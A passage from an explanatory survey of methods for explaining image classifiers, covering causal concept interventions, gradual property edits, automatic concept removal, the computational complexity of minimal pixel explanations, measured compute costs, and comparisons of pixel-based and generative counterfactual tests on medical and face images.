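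Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, built a working example for celebrity portraits. One of their classifiers classifies people as young or not. Their causal graph has arrows from youth to grey hair and glasses, but none from grey hair back to youth. The intervention do(Young = 0) makes the person old, which makes grey hair and glasses more likely.

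For a single photograph that the classifier labels "young", the method works as follows:

1. It keeps the concepts that age doesn't influence, such as gender, as they are.
2. It uses a structural causal model to work out how likely each combination of grey hair and glasses would be if this person were old.
3. StarGAN draws an older version of the face for each combination.
4. The classifier labels each version, and the method adds up the probabilities of the combinations labelled "old".

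The total is the probability of sufficiency of old age for the answer "old":

P(answer becomes "old") = Σᵥ P(v | this person, do(Young = 0)) · [the classifier answers "old" for the image with v]

Here v is a combination of grey hair and glasses, and the square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise.

One of the paper's examples is a woman with neither grey hair nor glasses. The classifier responded to her four older versions like this:

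| Older version | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|
| No grey hair, no glasses | Young |
| Grey hair | Old |
| Glasses | Old |
| Grey hair and glasses | Old |

Making her older doesn't change the classifier's answer if her hair and glasses stay the same, and the probability of sufficiency is 0. The probability is 0.121 if they can change with age.

The score of 0.121 is low even though the classifier labelled the image "old" every time one of these signs appeared. According to the researchers' equations, a young woman without grey hair would have about a 7% chance of grey hair if she were old, and glasses account for the rest of the score. The equations are fitted to celebrity photographs and imply that about three-quarters of people would never go grey. Because the score depends on facts about people as well as on the classifier, the same classifier would get a much higher score for the same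 photograph in a population where most older women have grey hair.

### Two different questions about age

Holding hair and glasses fixed tests whether the classifier responds to other signs of age. For this woman, it didn't respond to the ones StarGAN drew. Letting hair and glasses change tests whether the classifier would have called her old if she had been old. It probably wouldn't have, because she would probably still have had neither grey hair nor glasses.

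Bjøru and colleagues prefer to let a change in one concept also change the concepts it affects. They argue that the direct effect, measured with all other concepts held fixed, depends on which concepts are listed. If age is the only concept, its entire effect counts as direct. If the list includes grey hair and glasses, the part of the effect that works through them no longer counts as direct. If the list includes every visible sign of ageing, age has no direct effect. The total effect, which includes effects through other concepts, is the same in all three cases.

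This is a good reason to say what stayed fixed when reporting a direct effect, but it doesn't make the total effect the better measure of what a classifier relies on. Someone checking whether an X-ray classifier uses chest drains as a shortcut needs to remove the drain and leave the lung alone. The total effect is more useful for predicting how a classifier will treat real people who differ in age.

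The total effect also requires a graph, which can't be confirmed from the pictures alone. Bjøru and colleagues had a language model choose the direction of arrows between correlated concepts. They made age and gender independent because they judged the correlation in the dataset to be spurious. They kept an arrow from gender to smiling to represent social expectations that the graph doesn't include, though they accept that the correlation might instead come from how the photographs were selected.

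Even a correct graph leaves some uncertainty, because several sets of equations can fit the same data. For the woman in the example, all the sets that fit gave probabilities between 0.121 and 0.138. The researchers warn that the range can be as wide as 0 to 1 when the observed combination is rare.

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim prove a related limit in *From Black-box to Causal-box*. Consider a smiling person whom a classifier labels attractive. In one causal model, the classifier responds to the smile. In another, it responds to a trace in the picture of whatever made the person smile. Both models produce the same photographs, labels and predictions, but they imply different predictions for the same person had they not smiled. A tester can run the classifier on any picture, but these data don't determine which picture would have resulted without the smile.

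Hwang and colleagues show that ordinary data can be used to work out what a predictor built from named features would output if the person had smiled, but only if the predictor doesn't use any consequences of smiling. It can use smiling and gender, for example, but not high cheekbones, because smiling raises the cheekbones. Leaving out features may reduce accuracy. Developers can use this approach for new systems, but it doesn't explain an existing classifier that takes pixels.

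The choice sometimes makes little difference over many photographs. For people whom the age classifier correctly labelled young, do(Young = 0) had a probability of sufficiency of 0.972 with the graph and 0.966 with all other concepts fixed. The difference was larger for a second classifier, which judged attractiveness. Adding make-up to young women whom it had labelled unattractive had a score of 0.410 if make-up could also alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.353 if it couldn't.

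When a concept doesn't affect any others in the graph, the two approaches give the same result. Adding grey hair alone changed 32% of "young" answers to "old" (58% for men and 18% for women). Adding glasses alone changed only 0.2%, although glasses were enough to change the answer for the woman in the example once StarGAN had made her look older.

### Changing a property gradually

Hair colour can change gradually. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give the example of a young person whose brown hair turns grey and then white. An age classifier might predict a higher age as the hair turns grey, then a lower one when it is white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown and white hair would miss the higher prediction for grey hair.

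Their paper, published at the 2026 WACV conference, uses a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black". At each step of removing noise, the model predicts the noise once with the instruction c and once without it, and combines the two predictions:

ē = e(z, ∅) + s · (e(z, c) − e(z, ∅))

Here z is the noisy code of the image and s is the strength of the instruction. Raising s from 1 to 15 in small steps produces a series of pictures with darker and darker fur. Penzel and Denzler run the classifier on each picture, estimate how fast its output changes at each point in the series, and average the absolute values. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average.

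With only two pictures, the score is the absolute difference between the two outputs. The average of this score over many images is like CaCE, except that increases and decreases can't cancel out. The researchers also shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times to test whether the changes follow the property or are noise.

One experiment used three classifiers trained to tell cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary data, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on the reverse. When the editor darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog, the predictions of both biased classifiers changed and those of the ordinary one did not. However, the scores were close, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. The score counts rises and falls alike, so an output that fluctuates can score as high as one that changes from "dog" to "cat". Over all the test images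 of dark cats, lightening the fur separated the classifiers better, with scores of 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased classifiers and 0.0015 for the ordinary one.

Darkening the dog's background gave much lower scores, from 0.00006 to 0.0006, and changed no answers. All three results were still statistically significant. A significant response is systematic, but it may be too small to matter.

The size of a step also depends on the editor. With the same settings, one animal's fur may darken early in the series and another's much later, so scores from different pictures don't measure the response to equal changes in colour.

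Penzel and Denzler also followed eight types of network through 100 rounds of training to classify faces as young or old, and repeatedly tested how each responded to greying the hair in one photograph. A DenseNet's score on this test rose and fell sharply even late in training, although the network classified the unedited photograph correctly after every round. A test result for one version of a classifier may therefore not hold for the next, even if both classify unedited photographs the same way.

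### Removing concepts with OCCAM

All these methods need someone to choose the concepts first. OCCAM leaves that to a program. As Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026) explain in *OCCAM*, a language model that accepts images lists the concepts it finds in a picture, such as "beak" and "feathers". A second model, SAM3, outlines each one, and a third, LaMa, removes it and fills the gap to match its surroundings. The concept's contribution is the resulting drop in the classifier's score for its original answer:

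contribution = f(original image) − f(image without the concept)

OCCAM needs only the classifier's scores, so it can test a commercial system through its public interface. It also combines the results from many images into a searchable database of which concepts matter for which classes.

In a test on about 15,000 pictures, removing the most influential concept found by OCCAM reduced a ResNet50's confidence by 94% on average, compared with 84% for CE-FAM, an older method that needs access to the network's internals. OCCAM also found a usable region in 99.6% of pictures, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM. But these figures don't adjust for the size of the removed region, and removing the whole object should lower the confidence of almost any good classifier.

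OCCAM's concepts include whole objects. For the class "macaw", confidence dropped most after it removed regions called "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" or "plumage". Removing the beak or the eye had little effect. An automatically written summary's suggestion that the classifier doesn't mainly rely on these parts is too strong, because removing the parrot also removes its beak and eye, and removing just the beak leaves plenty of other evidence.

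In another experiment, Russo and colleagues did adjust for size. They ranked concepts by influence for several classifiers that match pictures with text, then removed up to three of the most influential concepts from each picture. The accuracy of one version of CLIP fell from 69% to 23% after one removal and to 7% after three. The important concepts for the class "volleyball" included hair and smiling faces, as well as "youth" for a model called SigLIP.

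The concept "youth" shows how OCCAM differs from the other methods in this section. StarGAN can make a player look older, but OCCAM can only remove the region that SAM3 outlines for "youth", which presumably contains a person. Its test therefore can't separate the effect of the player's age from the effect of the player's presence. Although each mask is labeled with a concept, OCCAM is closer to masking with realistic filling than to changing a property.

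### Choosing the vocabulary

Bjøru and colleagues used a fixed list of concepts, choosing the attributes most strongly correlated with the property the classifier was meant to detect. They warn against selecting the concepts a classifier ought to use, since this could hide an unexpected shortcut. OCCAM's list is open, but it depends on what the language model identifies and what SAM3 can outline.

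Leaving a concept off the list can also distort the results for the concepts on it. If StarGAN learns only "young" and "old", it may add grey hair whenever it makes a face older, and the tester will attribute the entire effect to age. If "grey hair" is also on the list, training rewards StarGAN for keeping the two apart. Bjøru and colleagues point out that the risk is greatest when the same biased photographs train both the classifier and the editor, as in their example. The editor may then merge the same properties the classifier has confused.

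Penzel and Denzler note that a named test can examine a property that the classifier never learned to use. This is an advantage over a search that ranks influential factors, which may not list that property and so leave the tester unsure whether the classifier ignores it or the search missed it.

### Unintended changes by image editors

If an image editor adds grey hair and also roughens the skin, a change in the classifier's answer doesn't show that hair colour caused it. Bjøru and colleagues checked StarGAN's edits only by looking at them. They noticed that pictures with added grey hair were of lower quality, perhaps because the dataset has few grey-haired people, and accept that this may have contributed to the changed answers. StarGAN also treats age as either young or old. When it edits another attribute of a person who is nearly old, it may also make them look younger, which alone could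 change the classifier's answer.

Penzel and Denzler found more obvious failures. An earlier version of their paper, *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), shows two results of asking the editor to change the background and keep the fur as it was. In one, the background hardly changed but the animal did. In the other, the editor changed the background but also replaced the animal with a different subject. Penzel and Denzler suspect that such edits were rare in the editor's training data.

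They therefore replaced the editor with a simple formula that darkens or brightens pixels near the edges of the picture. This made the change predictable, but not perfectly separate from the animal. The ordinary classifier labelled some of the darkened dogs "cat", possibly because the darkening had reached the dogs. The researchers checked a small set of the fur edits by hand. They conclude that people still need to inspect the edited images.

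Russo and colleagues checked the edits automatically by computing the FID between the original and edited pictures, which was 0.76 on one dataset and 1.20 on another. They conclude that the drops in confidence come from the missing concepts and not from flaws in the filling. The low scores rule out gross damage to the pictures overall, but a small flaw that people barely notice could still affect the classifier. Filling random regions of the same size would be a more direct control.

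The safest edits in these studies didn't use a generative model. Some photographs of harmless moles contain colourful patches, which a classifier can learn to treat as a sign of health. Penzel and Denzler blended such patches into pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer. For a ResNet18 trained on data in which half of the harmless moles had patches, the score was 0.0053, and the model's average prediction changed from "melanoma" to "harmless". For one trained without patches, the score was 0.0006. Because the rest of the picture stayed the same, the change must have come from the patch or from what it covered.

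They also put a toy elephant, a giraffe and a stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed each as it rotated. CLIP matched the pictures to the correct name best when the toy was side-on and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. Few properties are as easy to change in the real world as the direction a toy faces.

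## What each kind of test costs to compute

Every test described so far runs the classifier on altered images. Pixel tests can need a great many runs because even a small image contains a huge number of subsets of pixels. Factor tests need fewer runs, but they require training a generative model and then using it to produce each image.

### What the proofs rule out

The three-by-three image has 2⁹ = 512 sets of pixels, and a computer can try them all. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and therefore 2^50,176 sets, a number with 15,105 digits. Complexity theory studies whether a cleverer method could avoid most of that work. It counts a problem as tractable if the work grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. Three classes of yes-or-no problem matter here:

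- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- co-NP contains the problems for which every "no" has such a proof.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could also consult a helper that solves any NP problem instantly.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no polynomial-time method solves a complete problem from any of these classes on every input.

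*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* proves that deciding whether a given set of pixels is a minimal sufficient set is co-NP-complete when the other pixels have a fixed baseline value. The problem is in co-NP because any smaller sufficient subset shows that the set isn't minimal, and a single run of the classifier can confirm that the subset is sufficient.

The hardness proof builds a classifier from a logical formula. Each variable in the formula has a pixel, which is visible if the variable is true and masked if it is false. The classifier outputs 1 if either the formula is true or every pixel is visible, but not both. The full set of pixels is then a minimal sufficient set for the output 1 exactly when no combination of values makes the formula true. Deciding whether a formula can never be true is a standard co-NP-complete problem. Kelly and Chockler prove that it is just as hard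 to recognise complete explanations, or sets of pixels whose masking changes the output.

A minimal set isn't always the smallest one, since another sufficient set elsewhere in the image may have fewer pixels. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied the smallest set for networks with binary inputs, counting a set as sufficient only if it guarantees the answer whatever the other inputs are. Under that definition, checking whether even one given set is sufficient is co-NP-complete. Deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k inputs exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and deciding whether changing at most k inputs can flip the answer is NP-complete.

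Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, extended these results to continuous inputs, such as pixel values. They also showed that finding the smallest set is NP-complete for a fixed baseline. This is easier than the version for all fillings because checking one set takes only one run, but it is still hard because there are so many possible sets.

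Finding a set that is nearly the smallest is not much easier. The same paper proves that, for a fixed baseline, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above zero. The whole image is at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty set, so this rules out almost any useful guarantee. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that a bounded approximation is unattainable even when every filling comes from a single reference image.

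These results all concern the worst case. A network trained on photographs may be much easier to explain than one built to encode a logic puzzle, and the 2025 paper notes that its theorems don't directly limit the running time of approximate methods. The proofs explain why practical tools don't guarantee the smallest set, but they don't rule out fast tools.

### Removing pixels one at a time

One shortcut is to start with a sufficient set and mask its pixels one by one, leaving a pixel masked if the classifier's answer stays the same. The tester stops when masking any remaining pixel would change the answer. The result is a minimal set if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that adding pixels to a sufficient set never changes the answer. If some smaller part of the result were sufficient, any larger part containing it would be too, so the tester could still have masked another pixel.

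Without monotonicity, the shortcut can fail. Suppose a classifier answers "odd" if an image has an odd number of black pixels, and the image is white except for a top row of three black pixels. With a white baseline, masking any one of the three leaves two, which changes the answer to "even", so the row looks minimal. But masking two leaves one, and the answer is "odd" again, so a single pixel is sufficient.

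Bassan and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that removing features one at a time doesn't always produce a minimal explanation of an individual answer. Real networks can behave like the "odd" classifier: in Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example, revealing a few more pixels of the photograph made a sufficient set insufficient. A search that removes pixels from the whole photograph may therefore stop before it reaches a small sufficient set, because the sets in between are insufficient.

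The shortcut does work for one kind of global explanation: a fixed list of pixel positions that preserves the classifier's answer with a chosen probability, averaged over a dataset. The 2026 paper proves that adding a position never lowers this average, so removing positions one at a time always ends at a minimal list.

That is of limited use for photographs, because the same position may show an eye in one picture and sky in the next. The procedure can also be slow, even though it runs in polynomial time. It tries every remaining position before each removal, which could take about 1.26 billion trials for 50,176 pixels, and each trial requires an average over the dataset.

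### How many images a search needs

ReX repeatedly cuts an image into four rectangles and tests combinations of them. It guarantees that the pixels it finds are sufficient, which one classifier run can confirm, but not that they are minimal. The number of classifier runs is at most proportional to 2^s × n × N, where s is the number of rectangles per cut, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting partitions. For an image of 50,176 pixels and the default s = 4 and N = 20, this product is about 16 million.

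The usual number should be far lower, because ReX follows only the smallest successful combination and stops when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels. If one rectangle is sufficient each time and every cut divides the area equally, seven rounds are enough. With 14 masked images per round and 20 starting partitions, ReX would need about 2,000 images to build its map. Extracting the sufficient set from the map takes more runs.

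It isn't clear how much larger than necessary the resulting sets are. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* describes them as very close to minimal on real images, citing their average size of 3% to 5% of the image. But a small set isn't necessarily close to minimal, and the paper's average for a vision transformer on ImageNet was 17%. Comparing the sets with exact minima would settle the question, but finding those minima is infeasible at this size. A set covering 3.3% of an image has nearly 1,700 pixels, and the number of its subsets has more than 500 digits. Trying to remove each pixel once would take only about 1,700 further runs and would eliminate some unnecessary pixels, though it wouldn't prove that the result was minimal.

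Grouping pixels into larger units reduces the number of combinations, but an image divided into 50 superpixels still has about 10¹⁵, so LIME tests a random sample of them.

Another way to avoid the search is to train the classifier to produce explanations with its answers. In the method Bassan and colleagues introduced in 2025, a network also outputs a score for each pixel, and the pixels above a threshold form the explanation. During training, the network processes each image a second time with the other pixels masked. One penalty applies if the answer changes, and another grows with the size of the explanation. The trained network produces an explanation in a single run. Developers have to choose this design before training, so it doesn't help an auditor explain an existing classifier.

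Latent factors make the search much shorter. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues explained a classifier of 3s and 8s using eight factors. Trying ten values of each, one factor at a time, takes 80 generated images and 80 classifier runs.

This sweep misses effects that appear only when two factors change together, a weakness it shares with changing single pixels. Testing every pair of factors at ten values each takes 28 × 100 = 2,800 images, about as many as ReX needs. Testing every combination of all eight factors takes 100 million. The figure of 80 images also leaves out the computation used to find the factors during the generative model's training.

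### Measured times for masking tools

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* reports how long each of its tools took on an Nvidia A40 graphics card. ReX and LIME each took about 4 seconds to produce a map of pixel importance, RISE took about 10, and the gradient-based methods took about 3. Grad-CAM was almost instantaneous because it needs little more than one run of the network.

Extracting a sufficient set of pixels from each method's map brought the total time to about 6 seconds for ReX and about 4 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM lost most of its speed advantage because its maps are noisier, so the extraction step had to reveal more pixels before the classifier gave its original answer again.

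If ReX tests about 2,000 images in 4 seconds, or roughly 500 a second, the 16 million runs in the worst-case bound would take about nine hours for one photograph.

Compute time also depends on the classifier. On a different GPU, an A100, Kelly and Chockler took about 6 seconds per image to compute sufficient and complete explanations for a ResNet50, but about 16 seconds for Swin_t, a type of vision transformer.

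### Measured times for diffusion methods

Diffusion methods were much slower at first. Jeanneret and colleagues timed three of them on 256 × 256 pixel images of faces, and list their hardware as an Nvidia GTX 1080, an older and weaker card. A teraflop here means a trillion arithmetic operations.

| Method | Teraflops per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| TIME | 98 | 45 |
| ACE | 279 | 62 |
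| DiME | 1,004 | 163 |

DiME needed ten times as many operations as TIME but took less than four times as long to run, so operation counts predict running time poorly.

TIME's figures are for its slowest setting, which uses 35 steps of noise. In a test on 1,000 faces, with the strength of the edit held constant, 35 steps flipped the classifier's answer for 93% of faces, 30 steps for 74% and 25 steps for 41%. A tester can save time by using fewer steps, but then has to rerun the method on more images.

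DiME spends most of its time producing a clean image for the classifier at each step, which takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 runs of the diffusion model in total. Using a one-step estimate of each clean image reduces this to about 60 runs.

Guo and colleagues measured a speed-up close to that ratio for MaskDiME, which uses such an estimate. On 1,000 faces from CelebA and a Tesla V100 card, it was over 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME. It also used about a tenth as much graphics memory as ACE, which may matter more than speed to a tester whose card has little memory. If the same ratio held for the larger faces in the table, MaskDiME would take about 5 seconds per image on the older card, roughly as long as ReX takes on the newer one.

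Bender and colleagues describe DiDAE as up to 2,000 times faster than the state of the art, SCE. The speedup depends heavily on the images. The table shows how many counterfactual images each method produced per second on one A100.

| Method | Coloured squares | Faces | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| DiME | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| FastDiME | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| DAE | 57.1 | 15.6 | 1.07 |
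| DiDAE | 47.8 | 14.3 | 0.35 |

DiDAE was about 2,400 times faster than SCE on the squares, about 700 times faster on faces and 17 times faster on tissue. The older autoencoder DAE was faster than DiDAE on all three datasets, and FastDiME was faster on tissue. DiDAE is fast because it doesn't use gradients, so each edit needs only one decoding.

Speed comparisons should also account for the share of edits that work. FastDiME produced 1.5 faces per second, but a second classifier confirmed a flip for only 8.4% of faces. SCE was 75 times slower, but had a confirmed flip for 96.5% of faces. If these shares apply to each image produced, a confirmed flip took about 8 seconds with FastDiME and about 52 seconds with SCE, or between six and seven times as long.

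Slow methods also leave researchers with weaker evidence because researchers repeat them fewer times. Bender and colleagues ran DiME, ACE and SCE only once each on the real and medical images because, they say, each run took days of computing. They ran DiDAE four times.

Even DiDAE is too slow to generate every possible edit. Its public dictionary for natural images has 6,144 directions, so editing 1,000 images along each of them would take about five days at the speed measured on faces. Selecting edits with the linear approximation avoids most of this work, but DiDAE then never tests directions that the approximation wrongly excludes.

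These tests can also take people's time. To repair a classifier, Bender and colleagues needed the teacher to judge each of 1,000 edited images. A person can instead judge each direction once, from a collage of examples. On the squares, this worked as well as separate verdicts from an unbiased classifier, with a gain of 80.1 compared with 79.2. On faces, the gain was 20.9 with collages and 32.7 with separate verdicts, because the directions were less cleanly separated.

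### Why the times don't line up

Times from different papers are not strictly comparable. DiME took 163 seconds per face in one paper and about 50 seconds in another that used a much newer graphics card. Image sizes, classifiers and software also differ between papers. The output differs too, and may be a map, a verified set of pixels, or an edited image that may or may not change the classifier's answer.

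Speed ratios are not entirely reliable either. In Bender and colleagues' test on faces, FastDiME was about 75 times faster than DiME, but the speed-ups reported for MaskDiME over those two methods imply a factor of only about 12. Rounding explains a little of the difference, since a rate given as 0.02 could be from 0.015 to 0.025. The rest presumably comes from differences in settings and hardware.

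### Training the generator

Most of these times exclude training the generative model. Jeanneret and colleagues report that this training takes "days" for DiME, ACE and two older methods based on a VAE and a GAN, but they don't say how many graphics cards it used. They report "hours" for TIME, which trains only its invented words. That figure excludes the training of Stable Diffusion, which others had already done on a far larger collection of images.

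Reusing trained models is now common. MaskDiME needs no further training because it uses diffusion models from earlier papers. DiDAE needs a decoder for each kind of image, but the same decoder can be used with different classifiers, and a trained one for ordinary photographs is available to download. For tissue, Bender and colleagues adapted a model that others had trained on microscope images. A hospital with an unusual type of scan might have to train a model from scratch.

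### An audit of 10,000 images

Suppose an auditor with one graphics card wants one explanation for each of 10,000 images. The times in the table are the measured times multiplied by 10,000, excluding all training.

| Method | Card | Seconds per image | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDAE, faces | A100 | 0.07 | 12 minutes |
| DiDAE, tissue | A100 | 2.9 | 8 hours |
| ReX, including the pixel set | A40 | 6 | 17 hours |
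| RISE, map only | A40 | 10 | 28 hours |
| TIME | GTX 1080 | 45 | 5 days |
| SCE, faces | A100 | 50 | 6 days |
| ACE | GTX 1080 | 62 | 7 days |
| DiME | GTX 1080 | 163 | 19 days |

Several cards can share the work, so even 19 days is a matter of money more than feasibility.

A trained generator pays for itself in computing time once the time it saves on each image adds up to the time spent training it:

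number of images = training time / (seconds per image without the generator − seconds per image with it)

None of these papers gives an exact training time, so suppose that training takes three days (259,200 seconds) on one graphics card, and ignore the differences between cards. A generator as fast as DiDAE on faces takes 5.93 seconds less per image than ReX, so it would make up its training time after about 44,000 images, during the fifth audit of 10,000. At the speed measured on tissue, it would take about 82,000 images. Compared with TIME, a generator running at the face speed would make up its training time after about 5,800 images, within the first audit. If a suitable generator already exists, no training is needed and DiDAE is faster than ReX from the first image.

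A generator that is slower per image than ReX, as DiME's was in these measurements, takes longer in total no matter how many images it processes. The time also depends on how many factors are tested. Testing five directions on each tissue image would probably take DiDAE longer than ReX takes to find one pixel set.

Methods that train a new generator for every classifier, as StylEx does, must test the most images before their total computing time is as low as ReX's. With three days of training per classifier, even a generator that drew images instantly would need about 43,000 images tested on the same classifier to reach that point. A developer who retrains the classifier every month would have to repeat the generator's training each time.

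## Comparisons of pixel and generative tests on the same classifiers

Some researchers have run pixel-based and generative tests on the same classifier to see which kind describes it more accurately, since the amount of computation a test needs doesn't show this. A few planted a shortcut first so that they would know the right answer.

### Counterfactual images without a generative model

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026), Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues alter images that a classifier labels healthy until it labels them diseased. They use pixel values from other images instead of a generative model. In preparation, they run ReX on a reference set of images that the classifier labels diseased, and store the explanation of each one. They then treat each healthy-labelled image as follows:

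1. Find the reference image whose pixel values are closest to those of the image.
2. Look up its explanation, which can be a sufficient or a complete set of pixels, and list the different values that these pixels have.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy-labelled image, at the point where the explanation is centred in the reference image. A clinician can choose another place.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
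5. If the answer is still "healthy", take further steps. If the image gets too far from the original, try a larger rectangle.
6. When the answer changes, smooth the outline of the patch.

ReX had found that those pixels were sufficient in their original positions, but the patch in Step 2 reuses only their brightness or colour, not their arrangement. A flip therefore shows that the patch is enough to change the answer, but not that the classifier is responding to the same evidence as in the reference image. The comparison didn't include patches made with values from outside the explanation, which would have been a useful control.

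The researchers tested two existing classifiers, one for tumours in brain MRI slices and one for malignant skin lesions. They used all 560 MRI slices and 277 skin images that the classifiers labelled negative, including those where the classifiers had missed disease. The main competing methods were GANterfactual, which uses a GAN, and MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion model. A simpler method pasted the explanation from the nearest diseased image onto the original.

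An altered image x′ counted as a success if it changed the answer of the classifier N and stayed within a distance t of the original x:

success = 1 if N(x) ≠ N(x′) and d(x, x′) < t, and 0 otherwise

One of the four distances was LPIPS, which uses a trained network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. With complete explanations, the new method succeeded on 85% of the MRI slices within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin images within 0.48. It succeeded more often than the other methods when the limit was low. The GAN changed the classifier's answer for most of the MRI slices, but its images were so far from the originals that none counted as a success on two of the four distances. On the skin images, the GAN, the diffusion model and simple pasting all did better than the new method once larger changes were allowed. Those changes could be drastic, as pasting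 replaced entire lesions and the diffusion model sometimes produced what looked like a different sample.

This measure favors the new method, which is designed to stay close to the original image. The method starts with a small patch and a faint change, and stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes. GANterfactual and MoPaDi are designed to generate a convincing image of the other class, so they need not stop at that point. The result is still informative, because any image that changes the answer puts an upper limit on the original's distance from the classifier's decision boundary, and a closer image gives a tighter limit. But this limit doesn't show what the classifier relies on in ordinary images.

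The GAN's outputs also resembled one another far more than the original images did. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues conclude that the GAN had learned one simple transformation for all images, and suggest that shortcuts in the classifier may have made this worse. If so, an auditor has good reason to examine the transformation, since a single change that makes the classifier label most healthy scans "tumour" may well exploit a shortcut.

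### Explaining one black box with another

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues object that generative tests explain one black box with another. When a generative model redraws a healthy scan and the classifier labels the result diseased, the visible changes may come from the classifier's decision boundary, from what the generative model learned about scans, or from an artifact of the search.

When ACE, a diffusion method that starts from an adversarial attack, edited faces to make a classifier label them "old", it gave some women dark patches on the chin. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) attributes the patches to a correlation between beards and age among the men in the dataset, and presents a method that avoids them. Its pictures look better, but removing the patches is an improvement only if they came from the diffusion model. If the classifier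 treats a dark chin as a sign of age, the patches were a correct finding and the new method hides it. The edited faces alone can't show which explanation is right, but darkening only the chin in an ordinary photograph and running the classifier on it would.

The pixel method also requires choosing ReX's baseline value, the distance measure, the shape of the patch and the reference images. Its inventors acknowledge that it may work less well if some kinds of disease are rare in the reference set. But the method's choices are much easier to inspect than the weights of a diffusion model, and changing one doesn't require any training.

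Defenders of generative tests reply that realism prevents meaningless changes. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, criticises methods that cover part of a scan with a fixed value or copy in a tile from another scan, because the results aren't believable. Murtaza wants to show radiologists a scan beside an image of how it should look, and to mark every visible sign of disease, including signs the classifier doesn't need. An audit instead looks for faults in the classifier. A small grey smudge that changes the output from "healthy" to "tumour" reveals such a fault, even though it is useless as a picture of disease.

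However, realism can also make an audit more reliable, even when it comes from a generative model that is itself a black box. Bender and colleagues tested their method SCE with and without its diffusion model on a classifier for images of coloured squares. Without the diffusion model, the share of images whose classification flipped fell from 100% to 48.5%. Only 41.4% of those flips also worked on a second network trained to imitate the classifier, compared with 96.1% for the full method. Retraining the classifier with the edited images removed 32.8% of its errors, compared with 93.4% for the full method.

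*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) compares edits to pixels with edits made through an autoencoder, for images on which a classifier has low confidence. Three methods that rebuild the image or change its latent code tended to produce realistic images without the problem that had lowered the confidence. A language model that accepts images named the problem correctly about a fifth of the time without a counterfactual image and about a third of the time with one from these methods. These images therefore helped, but the result doesn't show that they help more than pixel edits, because the comparison was with no counterfactual image.

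### Realism and closeness can conflict

He and Gori compared their GAN-based method, which doesn't use the classifier to make its images, with several diffusion methods on another set of brain scans. The table gives their results for adding tumours to healthy scans. Lower values in the third column mean smaller changes to the pixels, and lower values in the fourth mean more realistic images.

| Method | Flips, % | Pixel change (L1) | FID |
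|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 97.7 | 0.003 | 38.6 |
| DiME | 94.7 | 0.026 | 38.4 |
| FastDiME | 90.5 | 0.017 | 32.4 |
| TIME | 38.9 | 0.012 | 76.7 |
| He and Gori | 95.3 | 0.021 | 27.5 |

ACE changed the pixels only a seventh as much as He and Gori's GAN method did, but its images were less realistic. The better choice depends on whether closeness to the original image or realism matters more.

ACE uses a diffusion model but still makes very small changes, partly because it copies most of the original picture back. The large distances of GANterfactual and MoPaDi, compared with the pixel method of Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, may therefore reflect those two programs more than generative methods in general. The scans and classifiers differ between the two papers, so only a direct comparison with ACE could settle this.

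Bender and colleagues agree with Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues that realism isn't the goal. They prefer an ugly image that clearly shows what the classifier uses to a beautiful one that doesn't. They also think that closeness to the original image is overrated. If a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", faint changes to a combination of unrelated pixels are enough to flip the answer, but a person learns more from a decisive change to the mouth. The distance-limited success measure would score the faint changes higher.

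### What checking on the real classifier settles

A second reply to the black-box objection is that testers can run every generated image through the real classifier, as Bender and colleagues do with DiDAE. If the classifier answers "healthy" for one image and "tumour" for a second, generated one, then the difference between them is enough to change its answer, even if the generative model is flawed.

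It doesn't settle which part of the difference was responsible, or guarantee that people can see that part.

Bender and colleagues showed this by adding a small copyright tag to celebrity portraits so that it correlated with smiling, then training a ResNet18 on the portraits. DiME flipped this classifier's answer for 88.5% of faces, but only 12.4% of those flips also worked on a second network trained to imitate the classifier. On a smile classifier trained without the tag, DiME flipped every answer, and 91% of the flips also worked on that classifier's imitation. Using DiME's edits to repair the classifier that had learned the tag removed only 3.0% of its errors, compared with 69.6% for SCE.

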